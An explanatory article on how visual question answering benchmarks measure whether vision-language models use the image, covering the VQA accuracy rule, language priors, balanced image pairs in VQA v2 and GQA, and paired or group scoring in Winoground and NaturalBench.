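# Robustness of vision-language models to adversarial and unbalanced visual questions

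## Visual questions, unbalanced datasets and how answers are scored

Visual question answering (VQA) is the task of answering a question about an image in words. For example, given a picture with vegetables in it and the question "How is the veggies being cut?", the system should produce a short answer such as "diced". Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015), in *VQA*, proposed the task in this open form, in which people may ask any question and the answer may be any word or phrase. Earlier datasets were narrower; one allowed only answers from a list of 16 colours or 894 kinds of object. The hope was that doing well at the open task would require a fairly detailed understanding of the image, more than writing a caption does.

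Researchers build robustness tests to find out whether a correct answer is evidence of that understanding. The answer "diced" may come from the picture or from the question alone, since only a few answers are likely when somebody asks how vegetables are being cut.

### From classifiers to models that write

The systems of 2015 chose an answer from a list. In the best model that Agrawal and colleagues built, VGGNet, a neural network already trained to sort photographs into categories, turned the picture into 4,096 numbers. An LSTM, a network that processes a sentence word by word and keeps a running summary of it, turned the question into numbers as well. The model converted both results to lists of 1,024 numbers, multiplied the two lists entry by entry, and passed the product to a classifier, which gave a probability to each of the 1,000 most frequent answers in the data. These covered 82.67%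 of all the answers people had given, and the model could not produce a rarer one.

A vision-language model (VLM) takes an image and text as input and produces text. It still has an image encoder, but the encoder's output goes into a language model along with the words of the question. The language model writes the answer piece by piece, so answers aren't limited to a fixed list or length. PaliGemma, a small VLM from Google, works this way. The 2015 classifier could guess based on which answers were common in the VQA data, whereas a language model can also guess based on what it has learned from a great deal of other text, such as that bananas are yellow and that people dice vegetables.

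### The accuracy rule

People disagree about the right answer even when they look at the same picture, so Agrawal and colleagues collected ten answers to every question, each from a different person. They scored a system's answer by the rule

accuracy = min(number of annotators who gave the answer / 3, 1)

and averaged the result over all questions. The match has to be exact, after some cleaning. VQA's *Results Format Overview* lists the steps: the scoring program puts everything in lower case, turns number words into digits, and removes articles and most punctuation.

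Jolly, Pezzelle and colleagues (2018), in *The Wisdom of MaSSeS*, work through the vegetable question. Four annotators answered "diced", two "cubed", two "squares" and one "with knife", and the tenth gave a different answer. By the formula, "diced" scores 100%, "cubed" 67% and "with knife" 33%, and an answer that nobody gave scores nothing. The official program modifies this slightly by leaving out each annotator in turn, applying the formula to the remaining nine, and averaging the ten results. This keeps machine scores consistent with the way the dataset's creators computed human ones. For "cubed", eight of the ten rounds include both votes and give 2/3, while two include only one and give 1/3, so the average is 60%. "With knife" gets 30% in the same way, and an answer with exactly three votes gets 90%.

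The rule is easy to compute, but it has some odd consequences. In another of Jolly and colleagues' examples, six annotators answered "no" and four answered "yes", and either reply earns full marks. If no answer to a question gets four votes, even a perfect model can't score 100% on it. Jolly and colleagues proposed dividing an answer's votes by the votes for the most popular answer, which would give "cubed" 50% and ensure that every question has a fully correct answer. This was part of a larger metric that also considered how far the annotators agreed and how close their answers were in meaning. *FRAMES-VQA* (Huang, Maneechotesuwan and colleagues, 2025) still uses the old rule to score ten datasets.

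Split votes also raise the score of a system that always gives the same answer. In the first VQA dataset, "yes" makes up 58.83% of the answers to yes/no questions about photographs, but always answering "yes" scores 70.81% on such questions. The two figures come from different parts of the data, but much of the gap probably comes from questions where both "yes" and "no" earn credit. VQA accuracy is therefore not exactly the share of questions answered correctly, and the chance level for a yes/no question is not 50%.

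Exact matching suited classifiers, whose answers were mostly single words, but it suits VLMs badly. A model that gives the reasonable answer "The vegetables are in small cubes" scores zero because none of the ten annotators wrote that sentence. *A Survey of State of the Art Large Vision Language Models* (2025) notes that exact matching often rejects answers that people would accept, and that yes/no questions are the easiest kind to score. Yes/no questions are also among the easiest to guess. One common fix is to look for the reference answer anywhere in the model's output, but *MemLens* (2026), a benchmark of long-term memory in VLMs, points out that a long piece of reasoning can mention the right word in passing and then conclude something else.

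The other repair is to have a language model judge the answers. *Improving Automatic VQA Evaluation Using Large Language Models* (2023) proposed such a judge, compared it with human verdicts on three VQA benchmarks, and found that it recovered most of the correct answers that string matching had missed. By 2026 this was ordinary practice. *MemLens* uses a single model judge for all its accuracy figures and corrects for the judge's leniency towards answers of one to three words. *Beyond Entity Recognition* (2026) first accepts any exact match, then sends the remaining answers to three language models, which decide by majority vote. Using model judges is almost certainly fairer to the models being tested, but the judges also make mistakes, and the change in scoring means that accuracies from 2016 and 2026 are not on the same scale.

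### What makes a dataset unbalanced

The first VQA dataset has 204,721 photographs of everyday scenes from the MS COCO collection, with three questions for each, and 50,000 clip-art scenes. The VQA project released the full version in October 2015, and yearly challenges grew out of it. Agrawal and colleagues tried to prevent easy questions by telling the question writers that a "smart robot" could already name every object in the scene, and asking for questions that would stump it and that nobody could answer without the image.

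The writers still produced many questions with predictable answers. A language prior is the answer that a question's wording makes likely before anyone looks at the image. A dataset is unbalanced when its language priors are often right. *Yin and Yang* (Zhang, Goyal and colleagues, 2015) and *Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) report how strong the priors are for particular question openings.

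| Question begins | Likely answer | How often it is right | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| "What sport is" | tennis | 41% | Goyal and colleagues |
| "How many" | 2 | 39% | Goyal and colleagues |
| "What color are the" | white | 23% | Zhang and colleagues |
| "Is the man standing" | no | 69% | Goyal and colleagues |
| "Is there a clock" | yes | 98% | Goyal and colleagues |
| "Do you see a" | yes | 87% (VQA accuracy) | Goyal and colleagues |

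Goyal and colleagues argue that a dataset needs to spread out P(A|Q), the distribution of answers once the question is known. Evening out P(A), the distribution of answers across the whole dataset, would not help. Suppose that half of all yes/no questions have the answer "yes", but that every question beginning "Is there a clock" is a "yes" and every question beginning "Is the man standing" is a "no". P(A) is then perfectly even, but a system could answer every question of these two kinds from its first few words. Their paper also introduced VQA v2, a rebalanced version of the dataset built on this principle.

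The 87% for "Do you see a" arises because the question writers were looking at the image while they wrote. Someone who sees a clock tower may well ask whether there is one in the picture, but hardly anyone would ask that about a photograph of a kitchen. Seeing the image can also lead people to write questions whose answer is usually "no". In the clip-art scenes, 22 test questions begin "Are there leaves on", and always answering "no" to them scores 98.18%. Zhang and colleagues explain that people ask about leaves mainly when a tree has none.

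Other skews have different origins, which affect how much harm they do. Most real bananas are yellow, so a system that answers "yellow" without the picture will usually be right outside the dataset too. In the clip-art scenes, the answer to "Is the door open?" is always "no" because the clip-art library contains no open doors. The habit of answering "yes" to questions that begin "Do you see a" is worse than either for practical use. Agrawal and colleagues gave helping visually impaired people as a reason to work on VQA, and a blind person who asks whether there is a clock tower does so because they do not know.

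### Skewed data, learned skew and ignored images

Figures like these measure skew in the dataset, which anyone can count without running a model. They do not show whether a particular VQA model has learned the skew, and a model that has learned it may still use the image.

The accuracies that Agrawal and colleagues give for each type of question show that the same model, trained on the same data, can benefit greatly from the image on one type and not at all on another. They compared a simple model that received only the question with the same model given the image as well. On questions beginning "what sport", the question-only model scored 37.96%, about what it would score by always answering "tennis". With the image, the score rose to 81.12%. On "how many" questions, where the prior is about equally strong, the model scored 43.78% without the image and 40.33% with it. Agrawal and colleagues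 attribute the difference to image features that described the scene as a whole, which is enough to recognise a tennis court but not to count zebras. Whether a model ignores the image therefore has to be checked for each type of question. Even the "how many" result does not quite establish that it does, since a model can change its answers with the picture without becoming more accurate.

Researchers can test whether a model has learned the skew by changing the skew and checking how the score changes. The winner of the 2016 VQA Challenge scored 60.36% on the original validation questions but 54.22% on those of VQA v2, which suggests that it had learned the skew. It was clearly using the images too, because a question-only model scored just 41.40% on the same rebalanced questions.

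A more direct way to check whether a model ignores the image is to ask the same question about different images. In *Analyzing the Behavior of Visual Question Answering Models*, Agrawal, Batra and Parikh (2016) took 263 questions that each occurred with at least 25 images. For 56% of these questions, an early model without attention (a mechanism for weighting some regions of the image more than others) gave the same answer for at least half the images. For two models with attention, the figures were 42% and 40%. They called the models "stubborn" and suggested that the one without attention was picking its answer regardless of the image.

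This result is weaker than it sounds, because sometimes the right answer does not change between images either. People asked "What covers the ground?" only when snow covered it, so a model that always answers "snow" is always correct. Consistent with this, the models scored higher on the questions where they repeated an answer for just over half the images than on the whole validation set, by 2 points for the model without attention and by almost 13 for the challenge winner. Agrawal, Batra and Parikh say that such behaviour is in some sense "correct" given the training data, since the training objective is to reproduce the statistics of the dataset. Detecting a model that ignores the image requires images for which the same question has different correct answers, and the 2015 dataset had few of those.

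### The failures that tests look for

Researchers first built special datasets to expose reliance on language priors, then built others to expose other weaknesses. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned PaliGemma on VQA v2 and tested it on nine other datasets. It scored 86.29% on the VQA v2 validation questions, 71.73% on validation questions selected because a shortcut leads to the wrong answer, 78.90% on questions reworded without a change of meaning, and 49.82% on questions that people wrote to make a model fail.

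Its accuracy was even lower on some other datasets, at 42.08% on questions that require reading text in the image and 22.92% on VizWiz, a set of users' photographs, often of poor quality. Not all of these drops are failures of robustness, because some of the datasets are harder. A model that used every image properly would presumably also lose points on blurred photographs.

The remaining failure is answering when the model should abstain, either because the image lacks the evidence or because the model is too unsure. Standard accuracy does not capture this failure because a wrong answer and no answer both score zero, so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. *MemLens* avoids this problem by reporting, alongside overall accuracy, the share of answerable questions that a model attempts and its accuracy on those attempts.

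## Balanced image pairs

A balanced pair is one question asked about two similar images, with a different correct answer for each. For example, "Is the man standing?" could be asked about a photograph of a man sitting on a bench and another of a man standing next to it. Zhang and colleagues, and later Goyal and colleagues, built datasets from such pairs so that a model could no longer do well just by giving common answers.

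### Why each question needs its own balance

Balancing P(A), the distribution of answers across the whole dataset, would leave the language priors in place. Goyal and colleagues report that the answer is "yes" for 98% of "Is there a clock" questions and "no" for 69% of "Is the man standing" questions. In a test with 28% clock questions and 72% standing questions, "yes" and "no" would be about equally common overall, and a system that always answers "yes" would score about 50%. But a system that answers "yes" to every clock question and "no" to every standing question would score 77%, also without seeing an image.

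Blind accuracy is a model's accuracy on visual questions when it gets no image. The best a blind model can do is give the likeliest answer to each question, so

highest possible blind accuracy = average over all questions of the largest P(A|Q)

and P(A) does not come into it. To bring this down to 50% for yes/no questions, every single question needs "yes" for half of its images and "no" for the other half.

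Researchers use entropy to measure how spread out the answers are. It is zero when one answer is certain and rises as the answers become more even, up to 1 bit for a yes/no question. At the rates above, the standing questions have 0.89 bits and the clock questions only 0.14, so the clock questions need far more correction.

### Clip-art pairs

Zhang and colleagues used clip-art scenes because people can edit them, and they used only yes/no questions. Workers saw a scene with a question and had to change the scene as little as possible to flip the answer. For "Is a cloud covering the sun?", a worker could drag the sun into open sky. Workers were told to try changing a facial expression or pose first, then moving objects, and to add or remove objects only if that failed. The question also had to make sense for the edited scene, so for "Is the woman sitting on a couch?", a worker could make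 the woman stand up but not delete her.

Workers attempted this for 6,000 test scenes and succeeded with 5,328. The rest needed something the clip-art library lacked, such as rain for "Is it raining?". Ten people then answered the question for each new scene, and their most common answer did not always match the editor's intended answer. About 80% of the scenes in the balanced test had a partner with the opposite answer, compared with about 7% in the original test.

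Balancing the data with image pairs made image information much more useful. On the original test, a question-only model scored 78.90%, and a similar model that also received information about the objects in the scene scored 79.20%. On the balanced test, after training on balanced data, the two models scored 63.33% and 74.65%. The advantage from image information therefore grew from 0.3 points to more than 11. The question-only model did no better than always answering "no", which scores 63.85% on this test because the VQA accuracy rule gives credit to both answers when annotators disagree.

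However, training on balanced data lowered the accuracy of the model with the image from 79.20% to 72.80% on the original test, presumably because the model had not learned a skew that was still useful there.

### How VQA v2 pairs photographs

Nobody could edit photographs this finely in 2016, so Goyal and colleagues had workers look for a second photograph instead. They extended the method to all kinds of questions and applied it to the whole of the first VQA dataset, in three steps:

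1. VGGNet, the image network from the 2015 VQA model, turns each photograph into a list of numbers. The 24 photographs whose numbers are closest to those of the original image become the candidates.
2. A worker sees the 24 candidates, the question and the original answer. The worker picks a photograph for which the question makes sense and the answer is different, or selects "not possible". For "What is the woman doing?", the photograph has to show a woman.
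3. Ten other workers answer the question for the chosen photograph. Their most common answer becomes the new answer.

The training set grew from 248,349 questions to 443,757, and VQA's download page lists which questions form pairs. The answers also became more varied, and their entropy, averaged over question types, rose by 56%. On the "what sport" questions, "baseball" slightly overtook "tennis", and frisbee, skiing and surfing became more common.

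Researchers still use the dataset. *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws* (2026), for instance, describes an experiment that trains small classifiers on 434,885 of its questions.

### What the drop in accuracy proves

Goyal and colleagues tested a language-only model and three models that also use the image. Deeper LSTM was introduced with the first VQA dataset in 2015. HieCoAtt uses attention over the image and the words of the question. MCB, which uses attention over the image, won the 2016 VQA Challenge. In the table, "unbalanced" means the first VQA dataset and "balanced" means VQA v2. All scores are VQA accuracy in per cent on validation questions.

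| Training data | Test data | Always "yes" | Language-only | Deeper LSTM | HieCoAtt | MCB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbalanced | Unbalanced | 27.38 | 48.21 | 54.40 | 57.09 | 60.36 |
| Unbalanced | Balanced | 24.04 | 41.40 | 47.56 | 50.31 | 54.22 |
| Balanced, about equal size | Balanced | 24.04 | 41.47 | 49.23 | 51.88 | 56.08 |
| Balanced, full size | Balanced | 24.04 | 43.01 | 51.62 | 54.57 | 59.14 |

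Balancing only the test set, and not the training data, lowers the language-only model's accuracy from 48.2% to 41.4% and MCB's from 60.4% to 54.2%. These averages understate the effect because the balanced test set still contains the old questions with their old images. The old validation set has 121,512 questions and the balanced one has 214,354. If the models did as well as before on the old part, MCB scored only about 46% on the new images and the language-only model about 32%.

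The language-only model never sees an image, so its score can only have fallen because the answers changed. Language priors had therefore raised its score on the old test. The other models fell by about the same number of points, so they had probably been benefiting from the same priors, but they still scored higher than the language-only model. MCB was ahead of it by 12.2 points on the old test and 12.8 on the balanced one.

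Accuracy may also have fallen for a second reason in the models that use images. The new photographs have VGGNet features very similar to those of the originals, and both Deeper LSTM and HieCoAtt got their image information from VGGNet. The balanced test is therefore visually harder as well as less predictable, so the drop may overstate how much of the models' accuracy came from guessing.

Retraining on balanced data gives cleaner evidence. With a new training set about the same size as the old one, MCB recovers 1.9 of the 6.1 points it lost. The test is also unchanged, so the gain probably comes from the balance of the data. The language-only model recovers almost nothing, so MCB must be making better use of the images.

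Training on the full balanced set, which is nearly twice as large, raises MCB's accuracy to 59.1%, a total recovery of 4.9 points. More than half of this recovery appears only with the extra data, and Goyal and colleagues conclude that the models of the time needed more training data. They did not train a model on an unbalanced set of the same size, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the extra gain depends on the added data being balanced.

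The recovery also depends on the type of question. MCB's accuracy on yes/no questions fell from 81.20% to 70.40%, and training on a balanced set of the same size raised it to 74.89%. On questions whose answer is neither yes/no nor a number, its accuracy fell from 51.19% to 47.90%, and the same retraining left it at 47.43%. One likely reason is that the second image of a yes/no pair always has the opposite answer, which cancels the prior completely, whereas the second answer to an open question can be almost any other answer.

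Models often failed to tell the two images apart even after balanced training. HieCoAtt gave the same answer to both images in 59.9% of pairs after training on unbalanced data, and in 49.4% after training on balanced data. Goyal and colleagues also tested whether a VQA model could find the photograph that the worker had picked from the 24 candidates. They ranked the candidates by the probability the model gave the original answer for each, lowest first. The worker's choice ranked in the top five 21.65% of the time, compared with 20.79% for a random order. The test is harsh because several of the candidates might have been valid choices, but a result so close to random is still poor. *On the Flip Side* (2018), which studies the same kind of task, questions whether good VQA scores are a sign of general visual reasoning.

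### Where the guarantee fails

Goyal and colleagues hypothesised that balanced pairs would force models to use the image. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an introduction to VLMs, still describes VQA v2 in these terms. The reasoning is that a blind model receives exactly the same input for both images of a pair, so it gives the same answer twice and must get at least one wrong. That is true, but it may well get the other one right. Here is what happens if a blind model meets four perfect pairs and always gives the answer that the wording makes likely:

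| Question | Correct for image 1 | Correct for image 2 | Blind answer | Number right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a clock? | yes | no | yes | 1 of 2 |
| Is the man standing? | no | yes | no | 1 of 2 |
| What sport is this? | tennis | baseball | tennis | 1 of 2 |
| How many dogs are there? | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 of 2 |

A model that answers without seeing the image scores exactly 50% on balanced yes/no pairs, because it gives the same answer for both images and that answer is right for only one of them. On open questions it will usually score lower, because its answer can be wrong for both images. For example, if one image shows three dogs and the other shows four, "2" is wrong for both.

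Blind guessing also raises the score of a model that understands some of the images. If a model understands both images in a fifth of yes/no pairs and guesses blindly on the rest, its accuracy is 60%. Giving credit only when a model answers correctly for both images in a pair removes the points gained by guessing, but the standard VQA v2 score counts each image separately.

The set of real pairs is also incomplete, because workers selected "not possible" for 22% of the original questions, about 135,000 in all. Sometimes the object was so small that none of the similar photographs contained it. In other cases the object was there but the answer never changed, as with "What color is the banana?", for which workers needed a banana that was not yellow. The method therefore tends to fail on the questions with the strongest priors, which need it most. Goyal and colleagues expected that showing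 workers more than 24 candidates would help somewhat, at a higher cost, but the collection may contain no photograph for which the answer to "Is the woman flying?" is "yes". Researchers have to edit images or make new ones to test priors this strong.

In about 9% of cases, the new image had the same answer as the old one, because the ten annotators disagreed with the worker who chose it or because that worker made a mistake.

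Together these gaps raise the limit on blind accuracy above 50%. Of every 100 original questions, 78 have a second image, which makes 178 questions in the balanced dataset. Suppose for simplicity that each has a single correct answer. A blind model that guessed as well as possible would get all 22 unpaired questions right, both questions in the 7 pairs with identical answers, and one question in each of the other 71 pairs. Its accuracy would be 107 out of 178, or 60%.

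Real blind models stay below this limit because they can't guess that well on open questions. After training on the VQA v2 training and validation data, the language-only model scored 44.26% on the test set, with 67.01% on yes/no questions, 31.55% on number questions and 27.37% on the rest. MCB, which also uses the image, scored 38.28% on number questions, so the image added less than 7 points there.

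### Balancing by discarding questions

Another way to weaken the priors is to throw away some questions that have common answers. Hudson and Manning (2019) did this in *GQA* with computer-generated questions about photographs. They object that the pairs in VQA v2 leave the answers to open questions largely unbalanced, and that pairing doesn't cover 29% of the questions. Their figure is higher than the 22% that Goyal and colleagues give, probably because it includes the pairs with identical answers, which make up 9% of the remaining 78%, or about 7 points.

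GQA starts from written descriptions of 113,018 images, which list the objects, their properties and their relations. A program combines these descriptions with 524 question patterns to produce more than 22 million questions, such as "What color is the apple on the white table?". Each question comes with a formal record of what it asks. Hudson and Manning used these records to sort the questions into broad groups, such as all questions about colour, and narrow ones, such as questions about the colour of apples.

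Within each group, their procedure works from the most common answer to the rarest, randomly discarding questions with common answers until the ratio of common to rarer answers is within a set limit. Suppose 700 of 1,000 questions about the colour of apples have the answer "red". Discarding 400 of the "red" questions lowers their share from 70% to 50%. A further rule keeps the answers in their original order of frequency, so "red" stays the most common.

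Hudson and Manning kept this order on purpose, because they wanted the data to resemble the real world and consider an educated guess legitimate when no other information is available. For the same reasons, they think that VQA-CP, whose training and test questions have deliberately different answer distributions, may penalize models unfairly.

The balanced version of GQA has 1.7 million questions, after further filtering by question type and similarity. Balancing raised the entropy of the answers by 72%, but this isn't comparable with the 56% for VQA v2 because the two datasets group their questions differently. Discarding more than nine questions in ten is practical when a program writes them, but it would be very wasteful with questions that people were paid to write. *A Survey on VQA* (Zou and Xie, 2021) reports that DVQA, a dataset about bar charts, also removes questions with strong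 priors.

According to Stanford University's GQA page, accuracy counts only the balanced test questions, whichever version of the dataset a model was trained on. A question-only model scored 41.07%, the best model that Hudson and Manning tested with images scored 54.06%, and people scored 89.3%. On open questions, the question-only model scored 22.69%.

On GQA, the question-only model's overall score is still about 10 points higher than the 31.31% from always giving the most common answer in the narrow group. A question's wording therefore helps predict the answer better than its group alone. Some GQA questions name two options, as in "Is it red or blue?", and the question-only model got 57.15% of these right, against 26.58% for the most common answer in the group. Balancing answers within groups is therefore weaker than balancing P(A|Q) for each question. GQA also does not match each question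 with a second, similar image, so researchers cannot directly check whether a model changes its answer when the correct answer changes.

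## Scoring pairs and groups instead of single answers

Question accuracy (Q-Acc) is the share of questions that a model answers correctly for both images of a balanced pair. Unlike with the standard VQA v2 score, a model earns no points for giving the same answer for both images.

Asking a second question about the same two images makes two more scores possible. Suppose one photograph shows a dog running with a stick in its mouth and another shows a dog lying next to a stick. The answer to "Is the dog carrying a stick?" is "yes" for the first photograph and "no" for the second, and the answers to "Is the dog lying down?" are the reverse. Image accuracy (I-Acc) is the share of images for which a model gets both questions right. Group accuracy (G-Acc) is the share of groups in which it gets all four answers right.

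A model that tosses a coin for each answer has a Q-Acc of 1/2 × 1/2, or 25%. Its I-Acc is also 25%, and its G-Acc is 1/2 to the fourth power, or 6.25%. On groups like the one with the dogs, some simple strategies score as follows (in per cent):

| Strategy | Accuracy | Q-Acc | I-Acc | G-Acc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin every time | 50 | 25 | 25 | 6.25 |
| Always say "yes" | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
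| Ignore the image: "yes" to one question, "no" to the other | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Ignore the question: "yes" for one image, "no" for the other | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

Ordinary accuracy is the same for all of these models. I-Acc does little to guard against language priors, since a blind model, which never sees the image, can reach 50% on it. A blind model that always follows the prior scores zero on Q-Acc, but a model that ignores the question can still score above zero. Both models score zero only on G-Acc.

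### Winoground

The format comes from *Winoground* (2022), by Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, which tests whether models can match captions to images. According to *Why is Winoground Hard?* (2022), the dataset has 400 items, each with two images and two captions. The two captions use the same words in a different order, as "a dog chasing a cat" and "a cat chasing a dog" do. The model rates how well each caption fits each image. It earns the text score if it rates the right caption higher for both images, the image score if it rates the right image higher for both captions, and the group score if it does both.

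Chance is one in four for the text and image scores and one in six for the group score. The group score requires both correct combinations to have higher numbers than both incorrect ones, and only one of the six possible choices for the top two numbers meets that condition.

Some well-known models do worse than that. *Adding simple structure at inference improves Vision-Language Compositionality* (2025) reports a group score of 8.75% for CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well a text fits an image, and 10.75% for the newer SigLIP 2. CLIP prefers the right caption for both images in 31.25% of items, but the right image for both captions in only 11%. A score so far below 25% suggests that CLIP often prefers the same image whichever caption it gets.

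### How NaturalBench finds its pairs

*NaturalBench* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2024) applied the format to VQA. Workers had picked the second images for VQA v2, but for *NaturalBench*, models found the pairs and wrote the questions, and people mainly checked the results.

The pairs come from Flickr30K, a collection of captioned photographs, and each consists of two photographs whose captions CLIP confuses. A pair qualified if CLIP scored at least one correct combination of image and caption lower than at least one incorrect combination, which means it would get no group score for the pair. A second model, BLIP-2, also had to fail on the same pair. About 2,000 pairs met both conditions, and annotators then removed about 800 in which one caption could describe both photographs.

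ChatGPT wrote the questions from the captions alone. Its instructions were to write one question with the answer "yes" for the first caption and "no" for the second, and another with the answers reversed. With a similar instruction, it wrote two-option multiple-choice questions whose correct option also switches between the images. Two annotators then looked at each image and chose one of the two answers or "Unanswerable". If they disagreed or did not confirm the intended answer, ChatGPT tried again, up to three times.

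Li and colleagues repeated the process with DOCCI, a collection of images with captions of more than 100 words. The English part of the benchmark has 7,600 combinations of image and question, in 1,900 groups of four. Another 2,400 combinations are in Chinese and Hindi. Annotating the whole set took about 500 hours at $14 an hour, or roughly $7,000.

This selection widens the gap between people and models by raising human scores and lowering model scores. Questions stay in only if two people agree on the answer, so people will do well on them, and pairs stay in only if CLIP or a similar model fails on them. Many VLMs use a version of CLIP as their image encoder and may inherit its blind spots. The selection is therefore probably not neutral between image encoders, although, as Li and colleagues say, they did not target any VQA model.

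### Scores up to 2025 and in 2026

Li and colleagues tested 55 models, including some from 2025 that they added after the first version, and had a separate group of three people answer the same questions. These are some of the results, in per cent:

| | Accuracy | Q-Acc | I-Acc | G-Acc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97.5 | 94.6 | 95.0 | 92.1 |
| OpenAI o3 | 86.1 | 73.4 | 75.0 | 55.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.2 | 67.5 | 68.8 | 47.3 |
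| GPT-4o | 81.6 | 64.4 | 66.4 | 39.6 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 79.9 | 61.3 | 64.0 | 36.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 68.9 | 39.6 | 44.6 | 14.8 |
| BLIP-2 (3B language model) | 56.2 | 14.0 | 17.1 | 2.1 |
| Chance | 50.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 6.3 |

LLaVA-1.5-13B, an open model from 2023 with 13 billion parameters, gets more than two thirds of single answers right but gets every answer right in only about one group in seven. BLIP-2 scores above chance on single answers but well below chance on pairs and groups, which a model can only do by repeating answers.

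A low G-Acc can have causes other than poor vision. The open model DeepSeek-VL-7B had a G-Acc of 0.6% on the Hindi questions. When Li and colleagues translated the questions into English and kept the same images, its G-Acc rose to 29.0%.

All the models in the table are from 2025 or earlier. *Towards Annotation-Free Validation of MLLMs* (Gu, Leong and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest NaturalBench results, for 11 open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. The best was InternVL3-8B, with a G-Acc of 36.2%, about the same as Qwen2-VL-72B, which has nine times as many parameters. Some newer versions scored lower than older ones. InternVL3.5-8B scored 18.2%, half as much as InternVL3-8B, and Qwen3-VL-8B scored 25.3%, compared with 33.6% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. None of these scores indicate how the largest commercial models of 2026 would do.

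LLaVA-1.5-13B scored 12.0% in this run and 14.8% in the original, probably because the prompts or settings differed, so gaps of two or three points between studies mean little. Gu and colleagues also give the chance level for G-Acc as 12.5%, which would put LLaVA below chance, but the correct figure is 6.25%.

Gu and colleagues also applied group scoring to benchmarks without paired images by asking about each option of a multiple-choice question separately, as in "Is this the answer?". A model earned the point only if it said "yes" to the correct option and "no" to all the others. On MMMU, a benchmark of college-level questions with images, Qwen3-VL-8B chose the correct option 54.9% of the time but passed this stricter test on only 22.9% of questions. Part of the drop comes from a lower chance level, because a random guesser with four options picks the right one 25% of the time but gets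 all four yes/no answers right only 6.25% of the time.

### Hard questions or repeated answers

Group scores are lower than single scores even for a model that makes its mistakes completely at random. If each answer is correct with probability p, independently of the others, then

expected Q-Acc = p² and expected G-Acc = p⁴

If LLaVA-1.5-13B answered each question correctly 68.9% of the time, independently of the others, it would get all four right 22.5% of the time (0.689 to the fourth power). It actually scores 14.8%, so most of the fall from 68.9% comes from requiring four correct answers, and only the last 7.7 points need another explanation. The same calculation predicts 44.3% for GPT-4o, which scores 39.6%, and 55.0% for o3, which scores 55.1%.

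It is also possible to work out how often a model repeats itself. On a two-answer question, repeating an answer earns one of the two points, so accuracy equals Q-Acc plus half the share of repeated answers. This means that

share of repeated answers = 2 × (accuracy − Q-Acc)

as long as every response is one of the two allowed answers. The remaining questions are those that the model gets wrong for both images. The table compares the results with what independent errors would produce, in per cent of questions.

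| | Right for both images | Same answer for both | Wrong for both images |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 39.6 | 58.6 | 1.8 |
| With independent errors | 47.5 | 42.9 | 9.7 |
| o3 | 73.4 | 25.4 | 1.2 |
| With independent errors | 74.1 | 23.9 | 1.9 |

LLaVA gives the same answer for both images on well over half the questions, far more than random mistakes would explain. It hardly ever swaps the two correct answers. When I-Acc replaces Q-Acc in the same formula, the rate of repeated answers to the two questions about one image is 48.6%, so LLaVA changes its answer more readily when the question changes than when the image does. Li and colleagues found Q-Acc below I-Acc for all but one of the models they tested.

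o3 may have some tendency to repeat itself even though its result looks like that of a model with none, because the calculation assumes that all questions are equally hard. Suppose a model is always right on half of the groups and has a 72.2% chance of being right on each answer in the other half. Its accuracy is 86.1%, the same as o3's, but its G-Acc is about 64% because its mistakes are concentrated in fewer groups. Real questions differ in difficulty, so without repetition o3 should have scored above 55%, and some repetition may have brought its score back down.

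The o3 model probably still leans towards repeating answers. It gets 1.2% of questions wrong for both images, whereas independent errors would give 1.9%, and differences in difficulty between questions would raise that figure further. The evidence is thin, though, because the gap amounts to fewer than 30 questions out of 3,800.

Differences in difficulty can also make a model repeat an answer even though it used both images. If a stick is obvious in one photograph and half hidden by grass in the other, the model may miss the half-hidden stick in the dog's mouth and answer "no" to the first question about the dogs both times. A high rate of repetition therefore shows that a model failed to tell two images apart, but not that it ignored them.

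Li and colleagues ran a comparison that makes it unlikely that most models score low because they ignore the images. They had ChatGPT write questions for random pairs of photographs instead of pairs that CLIP confuses. LLaVA-NeXT (Mistral-7B), a successor to LLaVA-1.5, had a G-Acc of 86.0% on the random pairs and 15.9% on the confusing pairs. If it had ignored the images, it would have scored close to zero on both. GPT-4o scored 72.5% on the random pairs, oddly lower than the much smaller LLaVA-NeXT, and 38.3% on the confusing pairs.

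### Forcing the two answers to differ

A model that says "yes" to both images may still consider "yes" more likely for one of them. To find out, Li and colleagues read off the probabilities that a model assigns to the two candidate answers, a₀ and a₁, given the question q and the image i. The model's answer is a₀ if

P(a₀ | q, i) − P(a₁ | q, i) > τ

and a₁ otherwise. The threshold τ is normally zero. Say that the difference between "yes" and "no" is 0.8 for the dog with the stick in its mouth and 0.4 for the other dog. With τ at zero the answer is "yes" for both, but with τ at 0.6 it becomes "yes" for the first and "no" for the second, which is correct.

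For their "debiased" Q-Acc, Li and colleagues set τ separately for each question so that the answers for the two images always differ. This raises LLaVA-1.5-13B from 38.6% to 86.2% and GPT-4o from 65.0% to 94.0%. The starting points differ slightly from the earlier scores because this method compares probabilities instead of reading what the model writes. For debiased G-Acc, they set τ so that two of the four answers are a₀ and two are a₁, which raises LLaVA from 14.4% to 49.7% and GPT-4o from 40.5% to 75.6%.

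The rule makes guessing easier too. A model that must give different answers to two images gets either both right or both wrong, so chance accuracy rises from 25% to 50%. For debiased G-Acc, there are six ways to choose which two of the four image-question pairs get a₀, so chance accuracy rises from 6.25% to one in six, as in Winoground.

Most of the gain remains after a rough correction for lucky guesses. The forced choice only matters for questions on which the model had repeated its answer, about 60% of the total for LLaVA. With the forced choice, LLaVA gets about 48 of those 60 points right and 12 wrong. If the 12 are failed guesses, about as many guesses should have succeeded, which leaves around 36 points of real gain. By the same reasoning, only about 5 points of GPT-4o's 29-point gain are luck. For G-Acc, LLaVA would reach 49.7% if it could order the answers correctly in 40% of groups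 and guessed in the rest, so about 25 points of its 35-point gain seem to be real.

These gains are real in the sense that the image moved the model's probabilities in the right direction. However, people using the model can't get them, because someone who asks about one photograph has no second one for setting the threshold. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure departs from the original task.

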